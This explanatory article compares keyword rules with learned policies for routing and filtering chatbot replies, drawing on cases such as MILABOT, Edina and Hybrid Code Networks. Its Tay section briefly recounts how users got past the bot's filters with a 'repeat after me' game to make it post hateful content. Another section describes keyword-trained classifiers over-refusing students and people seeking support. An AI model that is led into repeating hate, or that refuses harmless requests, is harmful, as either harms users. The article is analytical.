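# Hand-written word rules and learned policies in chatbots: blocking offensive replies and routing messages to specialist modules

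## What a word rule and a learned policy each do in a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Many chatbots use both hand-written rules that react to particular words and a model that has learned from examples and picks or composes the reply. A rule can override the model, remove some of its options, send a message to a component that specialises in one subject, or block a reply the model has already produced.

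Current products still offer both word rules and learned policies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a tool that can screen both what users type and what a language model returns. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists the tool's settings. Customers can block exact words and phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names, and can also turn on filters that detect broad categories such as hate, insults and violence.

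### One message, from input to output

The *message* is what the user says to the chatbot, and the *reply* is what the chatbot says back. Suppose a bored user writes, "I have time to kill, tell me about shooting stars." The message is harmless, but it contains "kill" and "shooting", which many lists of alarming words would include.

Once the message arrives, one or more components produce *candidate replies*, texts that the program could send. One component might fetch a fact about meteors, another might ask the user a question, and a third might search a film database because the message contains the word "stars". The program then chooses a candidate, perhaps checks it, and sends it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, a chatbot for small talk with 22 components that produced candidates.

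A large language model instead usually composes a single reply, one small piece of text at a time, selecting each piece from those that could come next.

### Lexical rules, and the chatbots that had nothing else

A *lexical rule* is a hand-written instruction that applies when a text contains given words, phrases or patterns. The simplest kind matches an exact word ("kill") or phrase ("time to kill"), and a set of such entries is a *word list*. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact notation for a set of strings. For example, `\bkill(s|ed|ing)?\b` matches "kill", "kills", "killed" and "killing" but not "skill" or "killjoy". A template pairs a pattern containing gaps with a reply that reuses whatever filled them.

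Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, written at MIT in the early 1960s and usually counted by historians as the first chatbot, already used templates. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program first scans the input from left to right for keywords. Each keyword leads to patterns such as (0 YOU 0 ME), where a zero stands for any number of words. That pattern cuts "It seems that you hate me" into four parts. The matching reply rule discards the first part and inserts the third, "hate", into a stock phrase, so the program can reply "What makes you think I hate you" without any information about what "hate" means.

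A sentence can contain several keywords, so Weizenbaum ranked them. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. "Everybody" ranks higher because people who talk in universals often have one particular person in mind, and ELIZA replies with a question about who that is. When a message contained no keyword, ELIZA replied with a remark without content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50 entries.

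A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace began in 1995, applied much the same idea on a far larger scale. It had roughly 41,000 pairs of pattern and template, compared with about 200 for ELIZA, according to Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* More than 500 volunteers contributed, and the program won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like computer, in 2000 and 2001. To expand it, the software logged messages that no pattern fully matched, and people wrote replies for them, starting with the most common. Wallace calls this supervised learning, although it consisted of people writing more templates.

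### Learned policies and safety classifiers

A *learned policy* is a trained model that decides what the chatbot does next, either by choosing among options or by generating text. Training adjusts a large set of numbers in the model until it does well on examples, so no person writes its conditions. Those numbers then determine how the model handles new messages.

A *safety classifier* is also a trained model, but it only estimates whether a text is offensive or unsafe, typically as a score. The builder sets the score above which the program acts. By itself, the classifier does not write or choose a reply.

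In practice the line between rule and model can run through the middle of a component. MILABOT had one that returned prepared answers to sensitive questions, such as what it thought of Donald Trump. It fired when two things were true: the message contained relevant keywords, and a trained model scored the message as close enough in meaning to a stored trigger phrase. The keyword half is a lexical rule and the similarity half is learned. Since both have to agree, the learned score can only narrow the set of messages on which the keywords fire. (Some of the trigger phrases had no keywords. For those the score decided alone, and no lexical rule was involved, although a person had written the phrase and the answer.)

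The film component in MILABOT also combined listed words with a learned part, but used the learned part to catch what the list missed. It first looked for an exact match with terms such as "release year", and tried learned word similarity only if that failed. To classify a borderline case, it helps to ask what happens when the listed words are absent. In the Trump example nothing is triggered, whereas in the film example learned similarity can still find a match.

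A classifier can also learn to behave like a word list. If every training example that mentions "suicide" or "firearm" is labelled "unsafe", the model can learn to flag the word rather than the harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, calls this the keyword shortcut. Such a classifier catches most harmful requests, but it also refuses requests from students, journalists and people looking for support. Because it learned this behavior from data, nobody can fix it by deleting a line from a list.

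### Where a rule can act

A builder can put a word rule at four points along a message's path, and the same words cause different problems at each.

The first thing a chatbot can check is the user's message. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, which documents a software library for adding checks to language-model applications, calls this check an input rail. It can reject the message, which stops all further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking personal data. If "kill" is on a list of words to reject, the question about shooting stars never reaches the model, and the user gets a *canned reply*, a fixed text that somebody wrote in advance.

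A rule can instead leave the message unchanged and limit the policy's options. It might supply a prepared reply, which leaves the policy nothing to choose, or it might remove some options and let the policy choose among the rest. Programmers remove options with an action mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which options the policy may pick. Suppose the rule removes jokes whenever "kill" appears. It wrongly applies to the test message, but the bored user loses only the jokes and can still hear about meteors.

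The third place exists only in chatbots that generate text piece by piece. Before each step the model gives every possible next piece, or token, a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Code can change the scores in between. vLLM, a program for running language models, has included a "no bad words" function that gives listed words a score of minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the model cannot produce those words, even if training gave them high scores. With "shooting" on the list, the model could still answer the test message by writing "meteors". Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents another such function, which stops a model from copying phrases from the conversation so far. In its example, a model playing Bob repeats Alice's remark that she loves cats. When the function forbids two-token sequences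 from her message, Bob instead says that his cats are very cute.

The last thing a chatbot can check is the finished reply. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) uses the term "filtered generation" for systems in which a safety classifier screens the model's output and a refusal replaces anything classified as unsafe. A word list can also screen the output, but a list that blocks "shooting" would stop a good answer beginning "Shooting stars are bits of dust", wasting the computation used to generate it. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, checks on the user's message and on the finished reply are the most common types in the company's library.

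### Counting the mistakes

A *false positive* is a harmless text that a rule or classifier flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful text that it misses. Two ratios measure these errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful texts that the rule or classifier flags.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 20 of them are offensive. A word list flags 40 messages, and 16 of those are offensive.

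| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 24 | 956 | 980 |

Of the 40 messages the list flagged, 16 were offensive, so its precision is 40%. It caught 16 of the 20 offensive messages, so its recall is 80%. It wrongly flagged only about 2.4% of the harmless messages (24 of 980), but those 24 were most of the 40 it flagged. This can happen when offensive messages are rare, so a low false positive rate means little without knowing how much harmless traffic there is.

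The counts also depend on who decided what is offensive. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another safety classifier, reports that a notable portion of the classifier's apparent false positives were prompts about topics such as covert poisoning or planned theft, which the benchmark had labelled safe. The classifier also made real errors, flagging harmless prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively or innocently.

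*Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts harmless prompts that look dangerous into 18 types, including lexical ambiguity, figurative language and dangerous verbs applied to harmless targets. The test message fits these three types: "time to kill" is a figure of speech that applies a dangerous verb to a harmless target, and "shooting" is ambiguous.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that had the persona of a 19-year-old woman and was designed to learn from the people it talked to. On 23 March it began posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reported the next day that it had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. Microsoft said in its first statement that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

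Tay had some hand-written protection. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites Microsoft sources as saying that it had filters for vulgarity, and Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* points to signs that researchers had programmed it to avoid certain subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner, a Black man, by New York police. Users found a way around these protections. When Tay politely refused to be drawn into an antisemitic remark, one user told it to "repeat after me", a game that produced many of the worst posts. Microsoft took Tay offline within days and, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, accidentally released it again on 30 March during a test.

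Other bot makers asked why Tay didn't have more blocks. In one reaction that Ftrain collected, the writer asked why it lacked a topic filter that would at least have stopped it from talking about Hitler. Years earlier, Wallace had warned that people are too untrustworthy to teach a learning machine unsupervised, and that many try to sabotage it.

It is less clear that learning was the main cause. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything, and a hand-written rule that checks finished replies would have worked against this however the model was trained. The rule's effect depends on its word list, though. A vulgarity filter would miss Holocaust denial phrased in clean language. Blocking the word "Holocaust" would catch it, but would also block an honest answer to a history question.

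*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names one class of failure after Tay, in which the system itself produces harmful content. It names another after ELIZA, in which the system goes along with something harmful that the user has said. "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but not after a hateful message, so a list of forbidden words applied to the reply alone will not catch it.

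### What speaks for each

Rules are predictable because the same text triggers the same rule every time, and the person responsible can read the condition to see why. They are also quick to change. A builder who sees users abusing a new phrase can add it to a list the same day, without a training run. Weizenbaum kept ELIZA's script separate from the program so that people could edit or replace it without changing the code, and scripts in Welsh and German soon existed.

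Word rules also take very little computation. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked code from Claude Code, its coding assistant, and developers found a regex in it that searches users' messages for profanity and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, found it ironic that a language-model company would use a regex for this, but told Scientific American that using a language model instead would be costly at that scale (*WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*). By his account, the regex only measures frustration and doesn't change replies. By contrast, a separate guard model adds computation and false refusals, as *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) notes of external guards in general.

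A predictable rule can still give a wrong reply. Game Developer gives the example of a template that greets anyone who types "My name is", using whatever follows as the name. If Bob adds that he was named after his father, the greeting includes the whole explanation as part of his name.

The bigger problem with rules is coverage. People can ask when a library opens in dozens of ways, and a template chatbot needs an entry for each one. *Chatbot Creation Options*, a guide for librarians, says a convincing chatbot needs around 60,000 entries or more. Serban and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever list the rules for open-ended conversation. Learned models can handle wordings that nobody listed. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) were drawn to the promise of covering new subjects without new handcrafting, but said that models had yet to fulfil it.

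Word lists and classifiers also differ in how they are repaired. When a word list wrongly blocks "time to kill", its owner can add an exception in a minute, but the exception fixes only that phrase. Repairing a classifier takes new examples and more training. HaloGuard's training data included pairs of harmful and harmless texts on the same topic, with 1,260 pairs built around violent keywords, to teach the model not to judge a text by the keyword alone. This is far more work than editing a list, but if it succeeds, the correction can carry over to phrases that weren't in the pairs.

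## Rules that override the learned choice of reply

A rule overrides a learned policy most fully when it supplies the reply itself. A *priority reply* is a candidate reply that a rule sends immediately, without using the learned policy on that turn.

MILABOT, the small-talk chatbot with 22 components, is a well-documented early case. A team in Montreal built it for the 2017 Alexa Prize, an Amazon contest in which Echo speaker owners could talk to *socialbots*, chatbots that university teams had made for open-ended conversation. Users could then rate the conversation from 1 to 5. Serban and colleagues wanted MILABOT to use as few hand-written rules as possible, and expected that with enough examples it would outperform rule-based systems. It still had some rules, which took precedence over everything it had learned.

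### How MILABOT chose a reply

On every turn, MILABOT ran its components and collected their candidate replies. If one of these was a priority reply, MILABOT sent it, and if several were, it chose between them using a fixed ranking of the components. For example, when asked "What is your name?", it replied that it was an Alexa Prize socialbot. The learned policy chose the reply only when there were no priority replies.

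On those turns the policy had to weigh more than the next reply. Suppose a user wants to talk about politics. A political joke may please the user for one turn and then lead to disappointment, because the chatbot can't debate. A news item may please less at first but prompt factual questions that the chatbot can answer. The policy was therefore meant to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the conversation, with later rewards counting for less:

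$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, $T$ is the number of turns, and $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. A neural network $Q_\theta$ estimates the return of sending each candidate, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. If $h_t$ is the conversation so far and $a_t^k$ is candidate number $k$, the policy picks

$$\pi_\theta(h_t) = \underset{k}{\arg\max}\; Q_\theta(h_t, a_t^k)$$

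which means the candidate with the highest estimated return. (Some of the policies computed a plain score instead of an estimated return, but in the user tests they also picked the highest.)

A priority reply $p_t$ turns this into a choice with two branches:

$$\text{reply}_t = \begin{cases} p_t & \text{if a rule has supplied a priority reply} \\ a_t^{\pi_\theta(h_t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

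Suppose three candidate replies have estimated returns of 0.4, 1.1 and 0.9. The policy would send the second, but if the first is a priority reply, the program sends it regardless of the estimates.

The network based its estimates on 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate reply, including the words they shared, the component that had produced the reply, and the kind of message it answered. In principle, the policy could learn that one component's replies suit questions and another's suit greetings. The team needed the network to finish within 150 milliseconds, because a slow reply would annoy users.

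### The triggers, and messages that mislead them

Each component had its own condition for proposing a reply or giving it priority. The conditions here are MILABOT's, but the misleading messages are invented.

Storybot told short stories, such as the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Its reply had priority when a message contained both a request word, such as "say" or "tell", and a story word, such as "story" or "tale". "Tell me if Toy Story is any good" contains both, so a user asking about a film would get a story. "Please don't tell me another story" would also get one. "Read me something about a dragon" would not, because it contains no story word.

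Evibot passed the user's words to Evi, Amazon's question-answering service. Its reply had priority if the message contained a question word such as "who" or "what" and Evi returned a valid answer. Requiring a valid answer helps, because many sentences with a question word have no factual answer. But if Evi failed to answer the whole message, Evibot sent it the parts that contained a name, and then the remaining parts. For example, "My sister, who lives in Paris, just had a baby" contains "who" but isn't a question, and Evi presumably has no answer to the full sentence. If Evi has an answer for "Paris", though, the chatbot responds to news of a birth with a description of the city. Serban and colleagues print a conversation in which Evibot responded to the words "star wars movie" by proposing "Star Wars movie a movie in the Star Wars series." That message had no question word, so the proposed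 reply didn't have priority and the learned policy could select a different one.

BoWTrump could propose a tweet from Donald Trump's account when a message contained a word from a list of names and titles that included "donald", "trump", "potus", "hillary", "clinton" and "obama". "Donald Duck is my favourite" matches "donald", and "My cousin Hillary is getting married" matches "hillary". These mistaken matches do less damage here, because Serban and colleagues don't describe BoWTrump's replies as having priority, so the learned policy could still prefer a candidate about cartoons or weddings.

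The team later added a similar component for *Game of Thrones*, with a list of about 80 names of characters, places and families. The list included both "jon snow" and "john snow" because speech recognition might write the name either way. As a result, the component also proposes quotations from the series when someone asks about John Snow, the Victorian doctor who studied cholera.

The SkipThoughtBooks component gave prepared answers to sensitive questions. In most cases, an answer required both a keyword and a high similarity score. The component existed largely because of a contest rule that socialbots should not state opinions on politics or religion. It also told people who had asked the socialbot to play music how to leave the program first. The team wrote 315 trigger phrases for the component, most of them paraphrases of one another, and 35 sets of replies.

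Requiring both conditions should keep "Donald Duck is my favourite cartoon" from triggering the rule, since it may contain a keyword but means something quite different from "What do you think about Donald Trump?" "What do you think about Donald Duck?" is harder to exclude because it is almost identical to the trigger phrase. If "Donald" counts as a keyword and the score clears the threshold, MILABOT may reply that truth is sometimes stranger than fiction. The double condition also lowers recall. "Is the man in the White House any good?" is close in meaning to the trigger phrase but contains no name. If no rule fires, the policy chooses the reply, and its candidates include comments from Reddit's politics forum, which are full of the opinions that the contest rule forbade.

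Under another rule, if the user greeted MILABOT, a component called Initiatorbot replied with one of 40 conversation starters, unless it had done so in the last two turns. The team had noticed that people who say "hi" often have no topic in mind, so a question from the chatbot helps start the conversation. But if the rule checks only for a greeting word, it also applies to people who do have a topic, so "Hi, my dog died this morning" could get the reply "Do you have pets?", which was one of the 40 starters.

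### The user tests

The team ran three tests with real users in the summer of 2017. They randomly assigned each user to one policy and discarded ratings from people who had already rated MILABOT. The first test, from 29 July to 6 August, compared six policies, with about 200 users for each. Five were learned, and the sixth was a hand-written rule that sent Evibot's reply if there was one and otherwise a reply from Alicebot, which used A.L.I.C.E.'s templates.

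Many of the training scores came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT), a site where people do small paid tasks. The workers saw a conversation with four candidate replies and scored each reply from 1 to 5. The ± figures in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Policy | What it used to choose | Average user score |
|---|---|---|
| Evibot + Alicebot | Hand-written order | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
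| Supervised AMT | Workers' scores for single replies | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | The same, adjusted towards predicted user ratings | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | User ratings of recorded conversations | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | Predicted ratings of recorded conversations | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning AMT | Simulated conversations with rewards based on workers' scores | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

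The Q-learning policy scored highest, and above the 2.92 average for all teams in the contest's semi-finals. Serban and colleagues report its lead over the others as statistically significant, but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Judging from the published intervals, if the Q-learning policy and the hand-written order were equally good, a lead this large would occur about 3% of the time. A gap this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The evidence for the best learned policy is therefore decent but not overwhelming.

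With real users, the other four learned policies did no better than the hand-written order. Yet on conversations set aside for testing, workers had given the replies that Supervised AMT selected an average score of 2.63, against 2.25 for the hand-written order. Workers judged one reply at a time, while users rated a whole conversation, in which a stock phrase that seems fine once can become tiresome. Speech recognition errors also added noise to the users' ratings.

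Unlike the other policies, the Q-learning policy learned by choosing replies in a simulation that used real recorded conversations and predicted what kind of message would come next. Perhaps because it could try things and recover from mistakes, it picked riskier replies with more content, such as newspaper readers' comments and web search results. Its replies contained 1.98 noun phrases on average, compared with 1.05 for the hand-written order.

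The second and third tests compared only the Q-learning policy and Off-policy REINFORCE, which preferred safe replies from Alicebot. From 6 to 15 August, with about 600 ratings per policy, Off-policy REINFORCE scored 3.06 and the Q-learning policy 2.92. From 15 to 21 August, with about 300 ratings per policy, Off-policy REINFORCE scored 3.03 and the Q-learning policy 3.06. Neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that more adults and fewer children were taking part as the school holidays ended, and that adults may have had less patience with risky replies.

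Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable. The users changed, and the team also altered Initiatorbot and the profanity filter before the second test (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*). The hand-written order was used only in the first test, so nobody knows how it would have done with the later users.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

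Priority replies were almost certainly active for every policy in the first test, so the narrow win for one kind of learning does not show that learning works better than rules. MILABOT consulted a policy only after it had found no priority reply, so a user who asked for a story got one whichever policy was in use. Serban and colleagues explain that their tests kept the rest of the system constant, or almost so.

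The tests therefore compare policies on the turns where the rules didn't decide the reply. They don't measure what the rules added, because no group of users talked to a MILABOT without them. Under every policy, not only "Evibot + Alicebot", a user who asked a factual question that Evi could answer could get Evibot's answer as a priority reply. The "Evibot + Alicebot" policy differed from the others only when there was no priority reply to send.

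The team would have needed at least two more groups to measure the rules' effect, one using the Q-learning policy and one using the hand-written order, both without priority replies. Even then, the average rating might not reflect the purpose of some rules. SkipThoughtBooks was meant to keep MILABOT within the contest's rules, and a user who wanted a political argument might well have given a higher rating without it.

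*Social Dialogue using an Ensemble Model with Neural Ranking* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes Alana, a rival socialbot whose test has the same gap. Alana always sent a reply from the first component on a fixed list that produced one: a quiz, a collection of facts and jokes, a weather service, a set of personality answers, then Evi. A news component came next if it could continue a story already under discussion. If none of these supplied a reply, a ranking function compared the remaining candidates. A version of that function with hand-set weights averaged 3.26 over 191 conversations, and one trained on user ratings averaged 3.28 over 272.

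A difference of 0.02 is too small to support Papaioannou and colleagues' conclusion that training on user feedback keeps improving the system. If Alana's ratings varied about as much as MILABOT's, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.1 between groups of this size. And since both versions used the priority list, we can't tell from the result whether the list was any good. According to *Entertaining and informative open domain social dialogue using ontologies and entity linking*, the next year's team did look at this by measuring what individual features of Alana contributed, including its rule-based systems, and found that they improved overall performance.

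### What a priority reply costs the learner

A priority reply also affects what the policy can learn later, because when a rule supplies the reply, the policy makes no choice that could be rewarded or corrected.

MILABOT's training shows this in two places. The first is the 199,678 scores the team collected from workers. The team sensibly used only turns without a priority reply for this task, since the policy would never have to decide on the others. As a result, nobody compared the priority replies with the alternatives. If a hundred users asked whether *Toy Story* is any good and each got a fable, the workers would see none of those turns, even though the film component might have had a better reply each time. The workers could, however, see BoWTrump's mistakes. If it proposes a tweet to someone who mentioned Donald Duck, a worker can give the tweet a 1, and the policy can learn from that.

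The second place is the *off-policy estimate*, which predicts how well a new policy would do from conversations that an older one held. Each recorded reply gets a weight:

$$c_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would send the reply, and the denominator is the probability that the old policy would. If the old policy sent a joke with probability 0.2 and the new one would send it with probability 0.4, the reward for that joke counts double. The sum of the weighted rewards is an estimate of the user score. If every reward is set to 1, the same sum estimates the number of turns in a conversation.

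This estimate of length excludes priority replies, since the policy takes no action on those turns. For Off-policy REINFORCE, the estimate was about 10 turns per conversation, whereas MILABOT averaged almost 19 turns with that policy in the first user test. Serban and colleagues don't report how many turns priority replies took, and we can't infer the number from the difference between these figures. The estimate was based on earlier conversations, and the team had simplified its weights in a way that made them less erratic but biased.

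A bad priority reply can also distort what the policy learns from other turns. In training Off-policy REINFORCE, the team divided each conversation's rating equally among its turns, except that a reply got no reward if the user's next message was negative. If Storybot spoils a good conversation with an unwanted fable and the user rates the conversation a 2, the low rating reduces the reward for the policy's own replies, including the good ones, even though the policy can't stop Storybot from doing it again.

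Random exploration doesn't solve this. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), which uses the same Alexa Prize task, describes training conversations from two agents that occasionally chose a reply at random instead of the one with the best score. Random choices show how users react to replies that a policy would otherwise never send. They can't do so on a turn where the program sends a priority reply before the policy can choose, unless the builder sometimes lets the policy overrule the rule. That would be harmless for a rule that answers "What is your name?" but reckless for one that handles suicidal messages.

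A safer way is to have people compare the replies outside live conversations. MILABOT generated all the candidate replies before it checked for a priority reply, so the team could have saved them and asked workers to score the priority reply alongside the others.

*The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a related chatbot that took a similar approach. It was entered in another 2017 contest, in which people discussed a short news text with a chatbot. Its Simple Answers component used regular expressions to catch questions such as "Who made you?" and return a prepared answer. In the contest, the program sent such an answer before checking any candidate's score. Otherwise it applied further rules, including a counter for signs of boredom, and used the learned scores only after several of these had failed to apply. The team used so many rules because its scoring network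 predicted whether users would like a reply with only 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

After the contest, the team showed paid workers all the candidate replies and let them pick the one they wanted. When a Simple Answers reply was available, they picked it 37% of the time, the highest rate of the nine components. Picking at random from nine would give about 11%. They picked replies from two neural generators, trained on Reddit and Twitter, about 5% of the time each.

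This is better evidence for priority replies than anything in MILABOT's tests, but Simple Answers hardly ever matched a message, so the 37% rests on few cases, mostly easy questions about the chatbot itself. In the other 63% of those cases, people preferred a different reply, and the contest version would have sent the prepared answer anyway. Some of those answers were probably acceptable second choices. Gontier and colleagues eventually wanted to remove most of the rules and choose replies by their scores.

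### Edina: rules first, then two kinds of data

Edina, the University of Edinburgh's entry to the 2017 Alexa Prize, also tried hand-written rules first. Its components ran in a fixed order, and each could reply or pass the message to the next. This order took the place of a learned router, and Edina had no learned policy like MILABOT's to compare all the candidate replies.

*Edina* (Krause, Damonte and colleagues, 2017) describes a chatbot with three main components. The first held the rules and replied only when the message matched one exactly. Its rules covered the chatbot's identity and preferences, sensitive topics, changes of subject, and a few jokes and games. The second looked for a suitable reply in a collection of written conversations. The third was a neural network that composed a reply word by word. It always produced a reply, though often a vague one.

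To build the collection, the team first tried pairing workers on Mechanical Turk, but both had to be online at once. It then asked single workers to write both sides of a conversation about films, music or sport, which was faster, cost half as much and gave surprisingly natural results. In total, 2,717 workers wrote 24,283 of these "self-dialogues" for just under $18,000.

The second component compared the user's message with lines in the collection and replied with the text that followed the best match. It cubed each word's rarity score, so sharing a rare word such as "Bowie" counted for far more than sharing a common one such as "favourite". The strength of the match also served as a confidence score, and if it was below 0.5, the component left the message to other components.

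This threshold worked fairly well. Team members rated replies from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the matching component had found them or a person had written them for that conversation. Matched replies averaged 3.08 with no threshold, 3.50 when confidence was above 0.5, and 3.60 when it was above 0.7. Replies written for the conversation averaged 4.09. The raters saw one of the four best matches, chosen at random. Edina would normally send the best match, which may have been somewhat better than these figures suggest.

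The rules had no such score. A message matched or it didn't, and a match won however well the next component could have replied. The requirement of an exact match kept this in check. "Tell me if Toy Story is any good" would trigger Storybot because two words appear somewhere in it, whereas a rule in Edina had to fit the message as a whole. The price was coverage:

| Source of the reply in Edina | Share of replies |
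|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 15.7% |
| Matched replies | 46.3% |
| Neural generator | 20.6% |
| Questions that steer the conversation to a familiar topic | 16.6% |
| Everything else | 0.9% |

Although the rules had priority on every message, they supplied fewer than one reply in six. The figures don't measure the quality of those replies, and the team's ratings covered only the matching component.

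One published conversation suggests where the rules fell short. The user brings up David Bowie, and Edina calls itself a major Bowie fan in a reply chosen by its matching component. The user then asks, "what's your favorite song". A rule matches those exact words, and Edina names a Britney Spears hit. The user next asks, "what's your favorite David bowie song". The extra words appear to stop the rule from matching, so the matching component replies instead, naming two Bowie titles. Shortly afterwards, another rule has Edina name Guns N' Roses as its favourite artist.

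Krause and colleagues count the rules as correctly used here, because the user had asked about the chatbot's preferences. That is literally right, but the user had to repeat the question with Bowie's name in it, which suggests that the first answer missed the point. The rule checked only the latest message, while the matching component also gave some weight to Edina's previous reply. The rule needed a condition on the conversation, such as not firing while a particular musician is under discussion. Better wording wouldn't have helped, since "what's your favorite song" is exactly the kind of question the rule was for. Alana's news component did have a condition on the conversation, as its reply took priority only if it continued the current story.

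Not all later socialbots kept hand-written priorities. *NAM from hybrid dialogers to neural responders* describes an entry to the fifth Alexa Prize socialbot contest, in 2023, whose main design had no rules. Neural networks produced candidate replies and other neural networks ranked them. Its builders argue that this design is simpler to program and copes better with new subjects, though they claim only that it "potentially outperforms" designs with hand-written selection.

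## Rules that remove options before the policy chooses

A priority reply takes the whole turn away from the learned policy. An action mask, a row of ones and zeros that code sets anew on every turn, takes away some of the options and leaves the policy to choose among the rest. If the policy gives option $i$ a probability of $p_i$, and $m_i$ is the mask's number for that option, the program multiplies the two and then divides by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

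$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

Suppose a restaurant chatbot's policy gives a probability of 0.5 to booking a table, 0.3 to asking how many people are coming and 0.2 to asking about price. A rule forbids booking until the user has given a party size, so the mask is 0, 1, 1. Multiplying the probabilities by the mask gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The chatbot can't book yet, but the party-size question is still 1.5 times as likely as the price question. With a priority reply, whoever wrote the rule would have had to choose the question.

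A mask with a single 1 leaves the policy only one option, so it works as an override. If the mask is all zeros, the program divides by zero, so builders need at least one option that no rule can remove, such as asking the user to rephrase.

### The AT&T voice dialer

*Demonstration of a POMDP Voice Dialer* (Williams, 2008) describes a telephone system that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees by name. Jason Williams of AT&T Labs built it by combining a hand-written controller with a statistical one. Because speech recognition often gets names wrong, the statistical controller kept a probability for each person the caller might want. It also estimated the long-term value of each action. The system lost 1 point for every action, gained 20 for a correct transfer and lost 20 for a wrong one.

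The hand-written controller listed the allowed actions, and the statistical part picked the one with the highest estimated value. On the first turn the system could only ask for a name. It could ask for a city only if several employees shared the name, and it could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the person. Within those limits, the statistical part behaved in ways the older dialer did not. For example, when a caller said "Junlan Feng" twice and the recogniser had low confidence both times, it combined the two pieces of evidence and transferred the call sooner.

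In *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, Williams forbids unwanted actions instead of penalising them, arguing that rewards express preferences, while businesses need constraints. For example, a ticket service must never print a ticket before asking where the journey starts, even if doing so would earn a higher reward.

He trained versions with and without the constraints, using between 10 and 10,000 simulated conversations and running the training ten times for each amount. Both versions eventually completed about the same share of tasks, and both beat the hand-written dialer, but the constrained version reached that level with far fewer conversations and varied less between runs. The combined system completed 97% of simulated tasks, compared with 92% for the conventional one. He used the same simulator for training and testing, so the gain might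 have been smaller with real callers.

The system estimated values from five features of the conversation, but two situations with the same features could have different allowed actions. Williams warns that this theoretical weakness may make the estimates wrong.

### How a Hybrid Code Network takes a turn

Williams later moved to Microsoft, where he applied the idea to a neural network. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, combine a network that chooses actions with code that a developer writes. Suppose a user types "somewhere cheap in Paris". The program then does the following:

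1. It turns the message into numbers that record which words are present and roughly what they mean.
2. It looks for known names and values. In the restaurant tests this was a plain string match against a list, which here would find "cheap" and "Paris".
3. The developer's code stores the price and the city, replacing any earlier values. It then sets the action mask and can add other facts, such as whether a database search found anything.
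4. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the conversation from turn to turn, receives all of this along with the previous action. It gives each possible action a probability. An action is either a call to a database or a reply template with gaps.
5. The program multiplies these probabilities by the mask, rescales them and picks the highest.
6. The developer's code fills the gaps in the template, and the program sends the reply or runs the database call. The chosen action becomes an input on the next turn.

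The paper's sample code also feeds the mask into the network in step 4, so the network's output can depend on which actions are available. The dialer's value estimates lacked that information.

The restaurant masks were simple if-then rules. For instance, they stopped the chatbot from offering a restaurant before the database had returned results, or from asking for something it had already stored. All the restaurant code, including the part that tracked names, came to about 250 lines of Python.

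These rules use stored facts, but a word list supplies those facts, so matching errors affect the rules too. If a user writes "nothing expensive, please", a plain string match finds "expensive" and stores it as the price range. The mask then removes the question about price. The user can still correct the mistake, but the policy can no longer uncover it by asking about price.

### What the mask added in the tests

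One test used artificial restaurant conversations generated by a set of rules. Hand-written rules therefore scored 100%, and so did the network, with or without the mask. The best earlier learned model had got 96.0% of replies right. The mask substantially reduced the number of training conversations the network needed.

Another test used conversations between paid participants and a spoken restaurant system. Here the mask slightly lowered the share of correct replies:

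| System | Correct replies | Conversations with every reply correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Network | 54.0% | 1.2% |
| Network with mask | 53.1% | 1.9% |
| Network with word meanings | 55.6% | 1.3% |
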